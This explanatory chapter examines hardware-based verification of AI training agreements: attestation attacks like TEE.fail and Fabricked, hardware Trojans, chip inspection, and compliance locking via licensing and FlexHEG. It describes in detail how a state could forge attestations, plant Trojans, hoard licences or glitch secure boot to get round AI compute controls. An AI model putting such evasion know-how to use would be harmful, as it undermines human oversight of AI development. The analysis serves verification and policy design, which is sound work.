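After the attacks reached newer machines, Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) listed three recent generations of its Xeon server processors as affected and repeated that attacks of this type are out of scope.

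For a Verifier, losing the attestation keys is worse than losing any particular data. With one of these keys, Chuang and colleagues could sign a false report about any machine, and the report would pass because its signature was genuine. *πCreds* (2026) concludes that extracting the key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". In the earlier formula for random checks, d (the probability that a check recognises a false record) falls to zero for every certificate that depends on the stolen key.

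Keys taken from the processor were enough to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing, as SecurityWeek also reported. The customer relies on the processor's report to tie the AI chip to a particular protected machine, and Chuang and colleagues could now forge that report. Without breaking into the Nvidia chip, they took an attestation from a chip in one computer, presented it as if it belonged to another, and passed the check while running AI programs with no protection.

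A Verifier could block the simplest version of this by demanding a separate report from every declared chip, so that one chip's report could not stand in for many others. Some commercial users have responded similarly, accepting only processors they know are in secure premises. But this still requires trusting whoever runs the premises. The researchers advise that users "must ensure they trust their cloud", which a rival government cannot do.

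TEE.fail requires the attacker to compromise the core of the operating system as well as insert the device, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). This might help the Verifier, because secure boot is supposed to keep the Prover out of the operating system under the agreement. However, the Prover had the machines to itself before the agreement began and may have taken the keys then, so the parties would have to issue new keys at the start and cancel the old ones.

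Ansari argues that the most sophisticated physical attacks do not scale, because even a very capable state could not economically edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. This is plausible for attacks that need an electron microscope or an ion beam, but less so for cheaper ones such as TEE.fail, which Schneier on Security describes as a three-minute attack. A forbidden run on 40,000 chips would occupy 5,000 servers with eight chips each. Even if the attack took half an hour per server, ten technicians could collect a key from every server in about six working weeks. Cost would not stop them, but cameras and seals might, because the technicians would have to open every server.

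Cameras don't help against attacks that use only software, two of which were published in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes an attack called Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge their attestation reports. It needs no physical access, and its developers reported that it worked every time. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how another team extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, also without physical access. A Verifier could therefore receive valid proof that a machine is up to date when it is not secure.

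Manufacturers can fix some software flaws with updates, and AMD has introduced measures against certain attacks on memory, but an update cannot undo the leak of a secret. Most of the published attacks come from university groups with small budgets, and an intelligence service could have found the same attacks earlier without disclosing them.

### Six obstacles to trusting the chips

Baker and colleagues group the problems with chip security features into six obstacles. They say two concern the industry's record and habits, which could improve, and the other four are inherent in using high-performance chips for verification. Their analysis also covers the ordinary processors in an AI cluster, which the 2025 attacks targeted.

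The first is a mixed track record. Besides the certified Trusted Platform Module that a graduate student broke in 2020, they cite failures of secure boot at Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia, and many vulnerabilities in Intel's SGX since it appeared in 2015. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. This count does not measure severity, and companies that search harder will find more flaws. Still, it amounts to about one a week in technologies that both companies had been developing for years.

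The chip industry's security practices are also weaker than the task requires. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. Intel reported that it found all 21 of its 2024 hardware vulnerabilities internally, and Nvidia said it had no programme for paying outsiders who find flaws. Companies that do pay seldom offer more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws. A government that wanted to keep such a flaw for itself could easily pay more.

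Chip designers trade security against performance, and one expert said it was very difficult to convince hardware companies to give up speed for protection. The memory encryption that TEE.fail defeated shows this tradeoff. Intel's earlier SGX design, for personal computers, protected 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some safeguards in the server version so that it could protect a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. The server version encrypts identical data the same way each time, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) identifies this as the property that TEE.fail exploits. The design was sensible for cloud customers, who wanted large protected machines and trusted the cloud company's guards.

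*Untrusted supply chains* are harder to deal with, because a certificate is worthless if the company that designed or made the chip added a way to forge it. The chips also work in an *untrusted environment*. Baker and colleagues address this with tamper-evident cameras against physical attacks and careful design against digital ones.

The last obstacle is that hardware is hard to change after manufacture. An update can repair some firmware, but a flaw in the circuits or in the permanent start-up program usually stays for the life of the chip. Baker and colleagues give the example of governments having to replace four million H100s, which would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. One study estimated that Nvidia shipped about that many data-centre chips in 2023, so a later recall could be much larger.

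The figure probably overstates the cost of replacing flawed chips gradually. If AI chips stay in use for about three years, their owners will buy replacements anyway, and governments could require the corrected design from then on. But if the corrected design took two years to reach the market, the last flawed chips would go out of use about five years after the discovery, and until then the Verifier could not rely on certificates from them. Some flaws may also be cheaper to fix than others. For example, fixing a weakness in a server's main processor might not require replacing its eight AI chips.

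### The case for using them anyway

Security features inside the chip are the only technical means of observing the computation directly. A power meter or a network tap takes measurements from outside the chip, and the Verifier has to infer from them what the chip did. In the earlier example, a 5 per cent error in estimating the cluster's work was enough to hide 5,000 chips. A certificate could identify the exact code, data and model used in each job. Baker and colleagues think that chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any approach.

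These features would also place little burden on an honest Prover in daily use. *πCreds* reports that many language-model workloads slow down only slightly in confidential computing mode, and companies already pay for the technology because it protects their own data. Ansari, relying on a 2024 source, says the central limitation of Nvidia's version is that it doesn't support several AI chips working together. The Blackwell servers now have that support, although a multi-chip server is still much smaller than a cluster of 40,000 chips.

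The iPhone is the best evidence that a company can get better at securing a device against its owner. In the early and middle 2010s, publicly known methods of jailbreaking iPhones were common. Baker and colleagues quote an assessment that such methods now work only on phones that have not been updated for several years. This is weaker evidence that a device could resist a state, because a state would not publish its methods. Apple also controls the phone's design, updates and approval keys, whereas a Verifier would have to agree on all three with the Prover.

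Designers could also move the security functions into a small, separate part of the chip that does nothing else. Security experts in six of the interviews thought such dedicated modules would help, because simpler circuits are easier to check. Nvidia's AI chips used a more general processor for these functions. A dedicated module would improve on current practice but not fully solve the problem, since researchers have often broken existing security modules.

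Open designs would let both governments examine the module before it is manufactured. Some designs for the circuits that start a chip securely are already public. The Verifier would still need to confirm that the finished chip depends on the published module rather than containing it as a decoy.

The software is easier to secure than it looks. A system that only has to run and record AI jobs could leave out most of Linux, which has millions of lines of code and in which researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in recent years. Some open-source hypervisors, the programs that keep different users' work apart on one machine, have only tens of thousands of lines that an attacker could target. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that such a hypervisor would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. Engineers might even prove mathematically that a program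 this small meets its specification, as others did for the seL4 operating system in 2009. Such a proof would not cover the chip that the software runs on.

### Where the technology stood in 2026

In March 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Summary*, an informal account of Scher and Thiergart's 2024 report. *Summary* warns that existing chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a private key. It says that simple versions of secure testing should be available soon, but that current AI chips may not be secure enough against a capable state. This largely restates a view MIRI already held, and the attacks of the intervening months support it.

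Ansari's April 2026 survey rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It places the use of protected environments to attest to AI workloads in the third category, "requires R&D", which means technically plausible but without working prototypes. It rates licence-linked attestation as near-term if based on existing commercial products, but as still requiring research if it must resist a state with physical access. Ansari based the ratings on published literature rather than new tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

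*PAL*M* doesn't contradict the rating. It describes a system for current hardware, but it excludes the attacks that separate Ansari's two versions of attestation. A prototype that works when the owner doesn't tamper with the hardware is useful to a regulator checking a company that has a reputation to protect, but it gives much less assurance to a government checking another country's compliance.

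Ansari does not think a treaty needs perfect chips. He or she proposes the standard inspectors apply to nuclear material, that a state attacking its own hardware should leave evidence somebody can find. A seal or an altered circuit can provide such evidence, but a stolen key does not, because a forged signature is identical to a real one. To meet this standard, chip features need evidence from outside the certificate. Inspectors could re-run part of the certified job on a trusted machine, or look for signs that somebody had opened the server. Either check could expose a Prover that had every key, if done before the forbidden run finished.

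## Hidden changes made before a chip is delivered

The Prover would not need to steal a chip's signing key if the factory had already built in a way to reveal it. Seals, cameras and guards would not prevent such a change, because they are installed after the chip leaves the factory. A software update could not remove the change.

A *hardware Trojan* is a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. Many have a trigger, which detects a rare event such as a particular number passing through the chip, and a payload, which then does the damage, perhaps by leaking a key or stopping a counter. Until the trigger fires, the chip behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to find the Trojan. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

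### Who could make the change

Several companies usually handle a chip before its buyer does. HiPEAC's *cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* describes one such sequence. The owner of a circuit design gives it to an outside design house, which turns it into a layout, the geometric plan of every layer. A foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) uses the layout to make masks, the stencils for printing the chip. Another company may then package the finished *die*, the piece of silicon itself. According to Rambus, a chip company, new US defence guidance considers sabotage at every stage from the first design requirements to delivery, and covers the software engineers use to design chips.

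Hardware security research often trusts the designer and suspects the foundry or the packager. An inspector can then compare the finished chip with the designer's files and treat any difference as suspicious. Baker and colleagues point out that this does not work if the designer may be helping the Prover. The designer could include a Trojan in the files, and the finished chip would still match them.

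The Prover has the same doubts about any monitoring device that the Verifier brings into the Prover's data centre. Each side can at least choose the suppliers of its own equipment. The AI chips are the hardest equipment for the Verifier to trust, because the Prover operates them and their suppliers may be on the Prover's side.

| Kind of change | What the attacker does | Who could do it | Why it is hard to see |
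|---|---|---|---|
| Added logic | Adds a small circuit to the chip | Designer, design house or foundry | The circuit may be a few parts among billions |
| Altered doping | Changes the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves | Foundry | The wiring and the number of transistors stay the same |
| Malicious design block | Sells the designer a ready-made circuit with a Trojan inside | Outside supplier of design blocks | The finished chip matches its declared design |
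| Substituted die | Puts a different piece of silicon into the package | Packager, or anyone who can open and reseal the package | The outside looks right, and the rest of the batch may be genuine |

TechWorks' *Securing the Silicon Supply Chain* (2026) warns that an attack could occur at each handoff between design houses, foundries, packaging facilities and distributors. An AI chip has memory dies in the same package as the processor, and each memory die goes through its own handoffs.

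A designer could also mislead the Verifier without a Trojan, by publishing false specifications. If each of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example did 10 per cent more work than specified, the Prover would have the equivalent of 10,000 undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones, or scanning a chip to work out how many operations it can do per clock cycle.

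Nobody knows how common hardware Trojans are. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek claimed that Chinese spies had put backdoors into the circuit boards of well-known American customers, all of whom strongly denied it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* notes that most such reports end in similar claims and denials. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, since a good Trojan would not be found. There is better reason for optimism about chips already in use, because a government would have had to sabotage them years before anyone had written the treaty or chosen its checks. But some changes, such as a weak key generator, would be useful against almost any system of checks.

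### A Trojan with no added parts

Chip makers mix small amounts of other elements into silicon, a process called doping, to control how each transistor conducts. Georg Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that a foundry could use doping to insert a hardware Trojan. By giving chosen transistors the wrong kind of doping, it could fix a circuit's output permanently at 0 or 1 without adding transistors or wires. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level* (2018), no hardware Trojans had been reported in practice at the time, so little was known about what one would look like.

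In one example, Becker and colleagues altered a random number generator based on an Intel design. Chips use such generators to make secret keys. They set most of the generator's internal bits to constant values, so that an output that should have had 128 unpredictable bits had only 32. The output still passed standard tests for randomness, but 32 bits allow only about 4.3 billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can search quickly. If an AI chip made its signing key with such a generator, a Prover who knew about the change could work out the key without opening the chip.

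An inspector can find this Trojan, but only by examining the chip down to its transistors, because the wiring looks the same as in a clean chip. Becker and colleagues expected the change to pass detailed optical inspection for that reason. Cankaya calls it nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy, which is too pessimistic. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), a reply to such claims, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues removed a chip's upper layers and photographed what remained with an electron microscope. The two kinds of doping differed in brightness.

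### Taking a chip apart

Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, written for people who keep secrets on hardware they did not make, explains that checking a chip requires a trustworthy reference to compare it with, a way to analyse the chip, and a reason for others to believe the result. Two rival governments would struggle to meet each of these requirements.

The inspection starts with a random draw from the delivered chips. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a post on Flashbots' forum, suggests registering every chip in a batch first and then shuffling them using a public source of random numbers, so that the supplier cannot know in advance which ones the laboratory will get. The post also suggests adding some deliberately altered chips and keeping a sealed record that they were altered. If the laboratory passes those chips, its passing of other chips is weak evidence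 that they are unaltered.

The number of chips the Verifier needs to sample depends on how the attacker made the change. A Trojan in the masks is in every chip made from them, so any one of those chips contains it. A packager can instead swap the dies in only some chips. By the earlier rule of thumb, if 5 per cent of the chips are false, a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, at a cost of $1.8 million. If only 0.1 per cent are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 chips, worth $90 million. A hundred altered monitors could hide a large training run, although a hundred altered AI chips would be of little use for running one.

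Technicians then *delayer* the chip, which means polishing or etching away one layer at a time. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, and uneven polishing may remove part of a layer before anyone has photographed it. Delayering destroys the chip, so a clean result is evidence only about the other chips, and only if they are the same as the one taken apart.

A dead chip also can't be identified electronically, so the Prover could claim that the laboratory had cut up a chip from somewhere else. The forum post raises this identification problem, along with the danger that an inspector might invent a finding. As one precaution, both sides could watch an electronic check of the chip's identity and then stay with the chip until the work is finished.

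After removing each layer, the technicians photograph the next one with a scanning electron microscope. Software identifies the transistors and wires in the images and works out how they connect, a process called *circuit extraction*. The software can misread a connection if the images are blurred, and a transistor with altered doping may look normal unless the technicians have chosen microscope settings that show the difference.

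The inspectors can now compare the result with the declared layout. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Endres Puschner and colleagues tested this comparison on four chips. One team introduced 40 small differences between the chips and their design files, and another team found 37 of them. All three misses were on the most advanced chip, which used a 28-nanometre process, and today's AI chips have much finer features. The comparison also produced about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million cells, the small standard circuits that make up a chip. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms, and an expert would have to check each one or trust software to dismiss it.

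### Faster scanning

Delayering could also be too slow to be useful. Suppose a chip has an area of 800 square millimetres, and a microscope records ten million pixels a second, each 5 nanometres wide. Imaging one layer would take about 37 days, and imaging 100 layers would take about ten years. The actual time would be shorter, because the wires in the upper layers are thicker and can be imaged at lower resolution.

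Baker and colleagues describe three ways to speed up this inspection. The laboratory could strip each of 100 copies of the chip down to a different layer, so that 100 microscopes can work at the same time. It could also scan several copies of the same layer at once, since it needs more than one to separate real differences from noise. Finally, it could use many electron beams on one layer. A machine that writes masks already uses up to 260,000 beams, though it is designed to write patterns rather than inspect them.

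Scanning a chip's layers in parallel, using separate copies for each layer, takes more equipment and destroys more chips. With three copies for each of 100 layers, the laboratory would use 300 chips worth $9 million, a small sum next to the price of a $3 billion cluster. But the method assumes that all the copies are identical. If 5 per cent of the chips had a Trojan in one layer, there would be only about a 14 per cent chance that any of the three chips set aside for that layer was altered. Scanning in parallel therefore works much better against a dishonest foundry than against a dishonest packager.

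The Verifier could save more time by scanning only the most important part of the chip, such as the module that holds the keys. At the speed assumed above, one square millimetre takes little more than an hour per layer. But the scan would miss a circuit elsewhere on the chip that bypasses the module.

The speed of inspection matters less if it happens before the parties rely on the chips. A laboratory that takes three months to clear a new batch inconveniences the owner but does not give a violator a head start, as long as the chips stay switched off or under guard in the meantime.

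### Checking the design itself

Even if a chip matches its layout perfectly, the design itself may contain a Trojan. Inspectors also need to know that the layout corresponds to the circuit the designer declared, and that the declared circuit contains nothing malicious.

For the first of these, they can use the circuit they have extracted, or rerun the designer's software to see whether it produces the same layout. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that modern design jobs use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single chip. The software may also produce a different layout each time, because its makers gave up repeatability to make it faster, in which case a mismatch would prove nothing.

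Judging whether the circuit is free of hidden changes is harder. Inspectors can read the design, attack it, or try to prove mathematically that it does only what its specification allows. Such proofs take a lot of work and are practical mainly for small circuits, though Baker and colleagues think AI could reduce the work. A ready-made circuit block from an outside supplier needs the same scrutiny, even if the chip's designer is honest.

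The designer would also have to disclose some of its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that this may be less damaging than it seems, because customers would have more confidence in the product and because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip companies' design work. The parties could try to examine the design on a computer that keeps it confidential, but they would then face the original problem of finding a computer they both trust.

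### Why one method is not enough

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, examined threats from design through to manufacturing and concluded that no single technique gives sufficient protection. The steps above suggest that this is because each technique misses some threats. Taking chips apart can reveal what a foundry changed but not what the designer intended. A design review cannot detect changes made at the foundry, and neither method finds a substituted die in a chip that inspectors did not select. Cankaya and colleagues cite the study as a reason to avoid processors that both sides must trust.

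Ilhan and colleagues recommend layers of protection, with the most effort going to the chips whose failure would do the most damage. This suits AI verification because a cluster may have 100,000 AI chips but far fewer monitors. They also propose having neutral third parties do the checking and suggest ways for companies to share manufacturing data without giving away secrets. It may be hard to find a laboratory that both Washington and Beijing consider neutral and that has the equipment for the newest chips.

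Nuclear treaty researchers have faced this problem for longer. Inspectors must confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead without learning its design, so researchers developed devices that analyse the measurements and reveal only an agreed result. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) explains that somebody must then check the device's own electronics and software for backdoors. According to Cankaya, three decades of attempts to build electronics that both sides could trust failed for anything more complex than extremely minimal chips, and one review found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) instead uses simple analogue circuits, which are much easier to check than a comparable digital system, but an attacker could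 still swap a component during manufacture or shipping. A treaty that relies on deterrence does not need proof, but the record is still discouraging because an AI chip is vastly more complicated than these devices.

### Choosing equipment that is easier to trust

A government can avoid some of this work by using a *trusted foundry*, a factory it has vetted. The US Department of Defense has such a programme. A trusted foundry helps most with the Verifier's own monitors, because the Verifier only has to convince itself that they report accurately. It does not reassure the Prover, who would be suspicious of a foundry vetted by its rival.

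Trusted foundries are also expensive. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry*, written for the British government, estimates that designing a leading chip costs $50 million to $100 million. It puts the cost of a new factory at about $20 billion, which is more than six times the price of the chips in the example cluster. Governments buy too few chips to keep such a factory busy. The National Defense Industrial Association's *Trusted Microelectronics Joint Working Group Team 4 White Paper* (2017) therefore looked for ways to use commercial factories safely. One is split fabrication, in which an advanced foundry makes the transistors and a trusted one adds the wiring. This makes it harder for the advanced foundry to tell which transistors are worth attacking, but it does not help if the designer is working with that foundry and tells it which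 ones they are.

Both governments could watch new AI chips being made, which Baker and colleagues list as an alternative or a supplement to taking chips apart. Observers would have to follow the masks and wafers for months through a factory full of trade secrets. Such chips would also take years to become common. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take two to five years to produce chips with stronger security and replace most of the existing stock with them.

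Simple chips made with older processes are cheaper and easier to check. They have fewer transistors, and their larger features are easier to photograph. Puschner and colleagues found every change in the three chips they tested that were made with processes of 40 nanometres or more. Each side can also choose from many more factories. Scher and Thiergart note that a separate processor for governance tasks can be much slower than an AI chip, and think that adding one to existing hardware, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, would take one to three years. Such a processor can fingerprint data or check a signature, but it cannot re-run a large AI model, so the Verifier would have to find fast hardware for that elsewhere.

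Open designs give both sides the same reference, which helps when neither trusts the designer, but they do not show that the factory followed the design. Scher and Thiergart mention OpenTitan, an open design for a small security chip, as one of the few precedents, and expect that it will be difficult to design a fast processor that both sides trust. A government that finds an accidental flaw in a published design might also keep the flaw secret.

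The Verifier can also run the same calculation on devices from different suppliers, accepting that any one device may contain a Trojan. If a Trojan changes one result, the results will disagree. Baker and colleagues suggest this for the Verifier's own hardware, where it would catch backdoors that do not all activate together. This requires at least twice as much equipment, and with only two devices, the Verifier cannot tell from a disagreement which one is wrong. The calculations must also give exactly the same answer on different hardware, which is easy to achieve for fingerprints but harder for AI models.

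Comparing two devices' answers does not catch a Trojan that leaks a key but leaves every answer correct. It also fails if the same attacker compromised both suppliers. Devices with different brand names may come from the same foundry or contain the same purchased design block, so the Verifier has to trace the suppliers behind each device before treating the two devices as independent.

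## Chips and servers that refuse prohibited work

Certificates, seals and duplicate calculations can expose a forbidden training run, but the chips keep running while the Verifier gathers evidence. *Compliance locking* would prevent the hardware from doing prohibited work. Baker and colleagues propose it for hidden clusters, which send the Verifier no certificates and which inspectors cannot visit. If every AI chip needs permission to run, the Verifier can withhold it even from chips in a cluster it has never found.

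### Offline licensing

The simplest lock gives a chip a limited allowance of work and stops it when the allowance runs out, like a prepaid electricity meter. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version, meant mainly to make smuggled chips useless, that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update.

A licence in this design is a small file that the regulator signs with a private key. It contains an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work), the identity of one chip and a serial number. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

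When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for a licence and checks the signature. It also checks that the licence names this particular chip and has a higher serial number than any licence it has used before, so that the owner cannot share one licence among many chips or use it twice. The chip then records the serial number, adds the licensed cycles to its allowance and begins work. It halts when the allowance reaches zero and looks for another licence. The owner can request licences by email and carry them into the building, so the chips can stay offline.

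Baker and colleagues suggest that, under a treaty, the Verifier sign a chip's next licence only after receiving workload certificates that show compliance. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a chip without a licence would slow to 1 per cent of its normal performance instead of stopping, and compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for customers who buy a licence. A state would have far more to gain from breaking the lock than Intel's customers do.

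A chip's owner controls what reaches it and could block a remote "stop" command. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, therefore regard letting the chip's authorization expire as the only reliable way to switch it off remotely.

How well licensing works depends on how long each licence lasts. The Prover could finish the forbidden run in 36 days using all 100,000 chips in the earlier example. If licences lasted 90 days, it could expel the inspectors just after a renewal and finish before any chip stopped. With weekly licences, it could complete at most a fifth of the run, unless it had saved some. Five spare licences per chip would be enough to finish. Petrie suggests that regulators require evidence that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

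Hardware limits how short a licence can be. The safest place to record used licences is a set of fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a working life of three years, each licence would have to last about 11 days. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number at every start and wait for the regulator to sign it. This needs no record of old licences but makes every restart depend on the regulator.

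The owner can also attack the meter or the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie proposes that the chip compare several clocks and discard its remaining allowance if their readings differ, but says defences for the halting circuit depend on how the maker builds it. He accepts that a firmware lock is open to physical attack, and hopes such attacks would be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes offline licensing as a "pause button" for AI development, also warns that attackers with large resources might tamper with firmware versions.

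### Locks that examine the work

A plain licence limits how long a chip runs but not what it runs. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, would add a check on the work itself. The design began with a concept by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. A tamper-proof enclosure holds one or more AI chips and a small *guarantee processor* that sits between them and the outside world. Baker and colleagues call such a device a compliance-locked server when it enforces rules.

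Suppose a rule limits the number of operations used to train a model. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performs and attaches a signed receipt to the result before passing it on. The next processor adds its own count. A processor blocks any step that would take the model's total above the limit. To keep the rules current, the processor could also stop the chip unless its owner regularly installs an approved update, for example every three months.

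In Dalrymple's original vision, the device would enforce internationally agreed rules automatically, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not achieve this. A chip searching software for flaws cannot detect whether its user intends to repair them or exploit them, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a machine to check. Governments also could not reasonably trust the physical protection before it had been in wide use, so Petrie and colleagues expect that inspectors will have to visit the devices occasionally. The need for visits considerably weakens the case for locking, because inspectors cannot visit hidden clusters.

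A Prover might also defeat the rule's purpose without breaking it, by training several models, each below the limit, and combining them into one larger system. Each guarantee processor would detect only a permitted model. Petrie and colleagues think a lower limit could partly compensate for this, since splitting a system into smaller parts probably makes it less capable.

A chip with an *allow-list* runs only workloads that the authorities have approved and signed, such as one model with its safeguards in place, so it doesn't have to recognise forbidden work. In the earlier example, the 60,000 chips that answer users' questions with an approved model could use an allow-list, and only the 40,000 training chips would need general licences.

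A list of approved workloads suits finished models much better than research, in which engineers change their code constantly. An approval may also be impossible to withdraw. Petrie and colleagues consider letting chips run approved workloads even after their general licence has expired, so that owners always keep some use of their hardware. But a model's dangers may become clear only after its release, and it would be hard to force an owner to install a new list that leaves the model out.

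### Why a lock must be stronger than a monitor

Evidence of tampering can be enough when a device only monitors how a chip is used. But if the device is meant to block prohibited work, a state that no longer cares about discovery could break it openly and start that work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls for an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules.

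To compare the two, suppose the Prover has an attack that succeeds on 80 per cent of chips and ruins the other 20 per cent. The attack also leaves a mark, which an inspector who examines the chip finds half the time.

If the chips are only monitored, the Prover has to attack 50,000 of them to get 40,000 for a secret run in the declared cluster, and then has to explain 10,000 dead chips. Even if it managed that, an inspector who picked one chip at random would have a 40 per cent chance of choosing an altered one and a 50 per cent chance of then finding the mark, or 20 per cent overall. Twenty such inspections would have about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^20) of exposing the Prover.

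The same crude method is good enough if the chips are locked and sit where no inspector can go. The Prover attacks all 100,000 chips, throws away 20,000 and trains on the rest.

| | 100,000 monitored chips in a declared cluster | 100,000 locked chips out of inspectors' reach |
|---|---|---|
| What the Prover must do | Alter 40,000 chips and hide it for 90 days | Make enough chips work |
| Chips ruined by the attack | 10,000, which inspectors would notice | 20,000, worth $600 million |
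| Chance that 20 random inspections find a mark | About 99 per cent | Zero |
| Effect on the forbidden run | Probably exposed at the next inspection | Takes 45 days instead of 36 |
| How long the protection must hold | Until the next inspection or test | As long as the chip is useful |
| If the Verifier later learns of the method | It can replace or reseal the chips | It cannot reach the chips |

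A tampering method that always worked and never left a mark would defeat both kinds of protection. The Verifier could still check a monitored cluster by re-running some of its declared work or measuring its electricity use. It would have no second check on a locked cluster in a hidden building unless a witness or an intelligence service found the cluster.

The Prover may not need to attack the chips one at a time. One proposed lock encrypts firmware that the chip needs to work, using a key that disappears when someone breaks the enclosure. But one unencrypted copy of the firmware would let the Prover run all its chips of that model, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. If the lock instead encrypted settings that differ from chip to chip, they would be harder to recover in bulk.

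Secure boot has a similar weakness. An attacker can make an unprotected chip accept unapproved software by disturbing its voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature. A Prover could spend years perfecting the timing on spare chips and then build a tool that repeats the attack. Updates may not help. Petrie points out that if the manufacturer ever signs a flawed version of the firmware, chips that last updated before that release can use it indefinitely.

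Ansari describes another design by Petrie, in which thousands of small security blocks each check the licence and control an essential part of the chip. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. This would make physical attacks harder, because the Prover would have to get around a great many blocks on every chip. However, a flaw in the blocks' shared design, or a stolen licensing key, would still let the Prover bypass them all.

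### What a lock adds

Baker and colleagues' strongest reason for locking chips is that the locks apply even to chips a Prover has diverted to an undeclared building. The Prover still has to obtain licences for those chips, and a licence can require the owner to declare them. A lock that holds also stops the violation before the Prover gains anything, so it does not depend on other governments' willingness to impose penalties. It could therefore work against a state that is openly breaking the agreement or a terrorist group that does not fear punishment.

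A lock that can be broken may still delay a prohibited training run. Suppose the only way to unlock a chip takes a technician eight hours. A team of 500 would need 200 working days to unlock 100,000 chips, much longer than the 36-day run, although the Prover could start training on the first unlocked chips sooner. If the Prover could not break the lock and the chips fell to 1 per cent of their normal performance, the run would take 3,600 days, or almost ten years.

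But these benefits apply only to chips that have locks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that chips with built-in protection would displace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one type of FlexHEG device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Somebody would first have to find those chips, and Baker and colleagues note that locking also depends on finding the factories that make new ones. Locking therefore only partly replaces other ways of searching for hidden clusters. Petrie and colleagues concede that a state with its own factories could also gradually leave the agreement by making chips without locks.

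Estimates of feasibility also come from a small group of researchers. Petrie designed the firmware licence and the security blocks, and co-wrote both FlexHEG studies. Petrie also co-wrote the paper by O'Gara and colleagues, which describes research on licensing for AI chips as only beginning. Ansari, who is outside that group, rated these proposals in an April 2026 survey and found that hardware off switches still require research and development.

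### Who holds the keys

A government that lets a rival license its chips gives that rival a way to shut them down. The rival might withhold renewals during a trade dispute or just before a war, when hospitals, banks and the armed forces could all be relying on AI. An accidental outage at the licensing office could also shut the chips down. If it lasted a day after the chips' allowances ran out, idling 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost $4.8 million.

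The signing key is also a single point of failure. If it leaks, a Prover can write its own licences, and if the licensing authority loses it, honest owners cannot renew theirs. FlexHEG designers keep the circuit that destroys a chip separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This avoids one route to sabotage, but the authority could still refuse to renew licences.

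Sharing the authority among several governments reduces the danger, but requiring more signatures makes a licence easier to block as well as harder to forge. If *m* out of *n* governments must sign each licence, a thief has to steal *m* keys to forge one, while *n* − *m* + 1 governments can block it by refusing. Petrie mentions a two-thirds rule as a possibility. With nine governments, a thief would then need six keys to forge a licence, and four governments could block one. Requiring eight signatures would make forging harder, but would let two governments shut down any country's chips.

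In an agreement between two states, the Prover can license its own forbidden run if either state's signature is enough. Requiring both signatures prevents this, but it lets each state switch off the other's chips by refusing to sign.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers requiring consensus among approving states to protect against abuse, or alternatively a supermajority. It also considers a baseline set of rules, a "bill of rights", that would leave owners some permitted uses if the approvers could not agree. This would make a veto less damaging, but a state that had lost its licence for cheating would also keep those uses.

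None of these mechanisms exists yet. Ansari rates multi-party control of training runs as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

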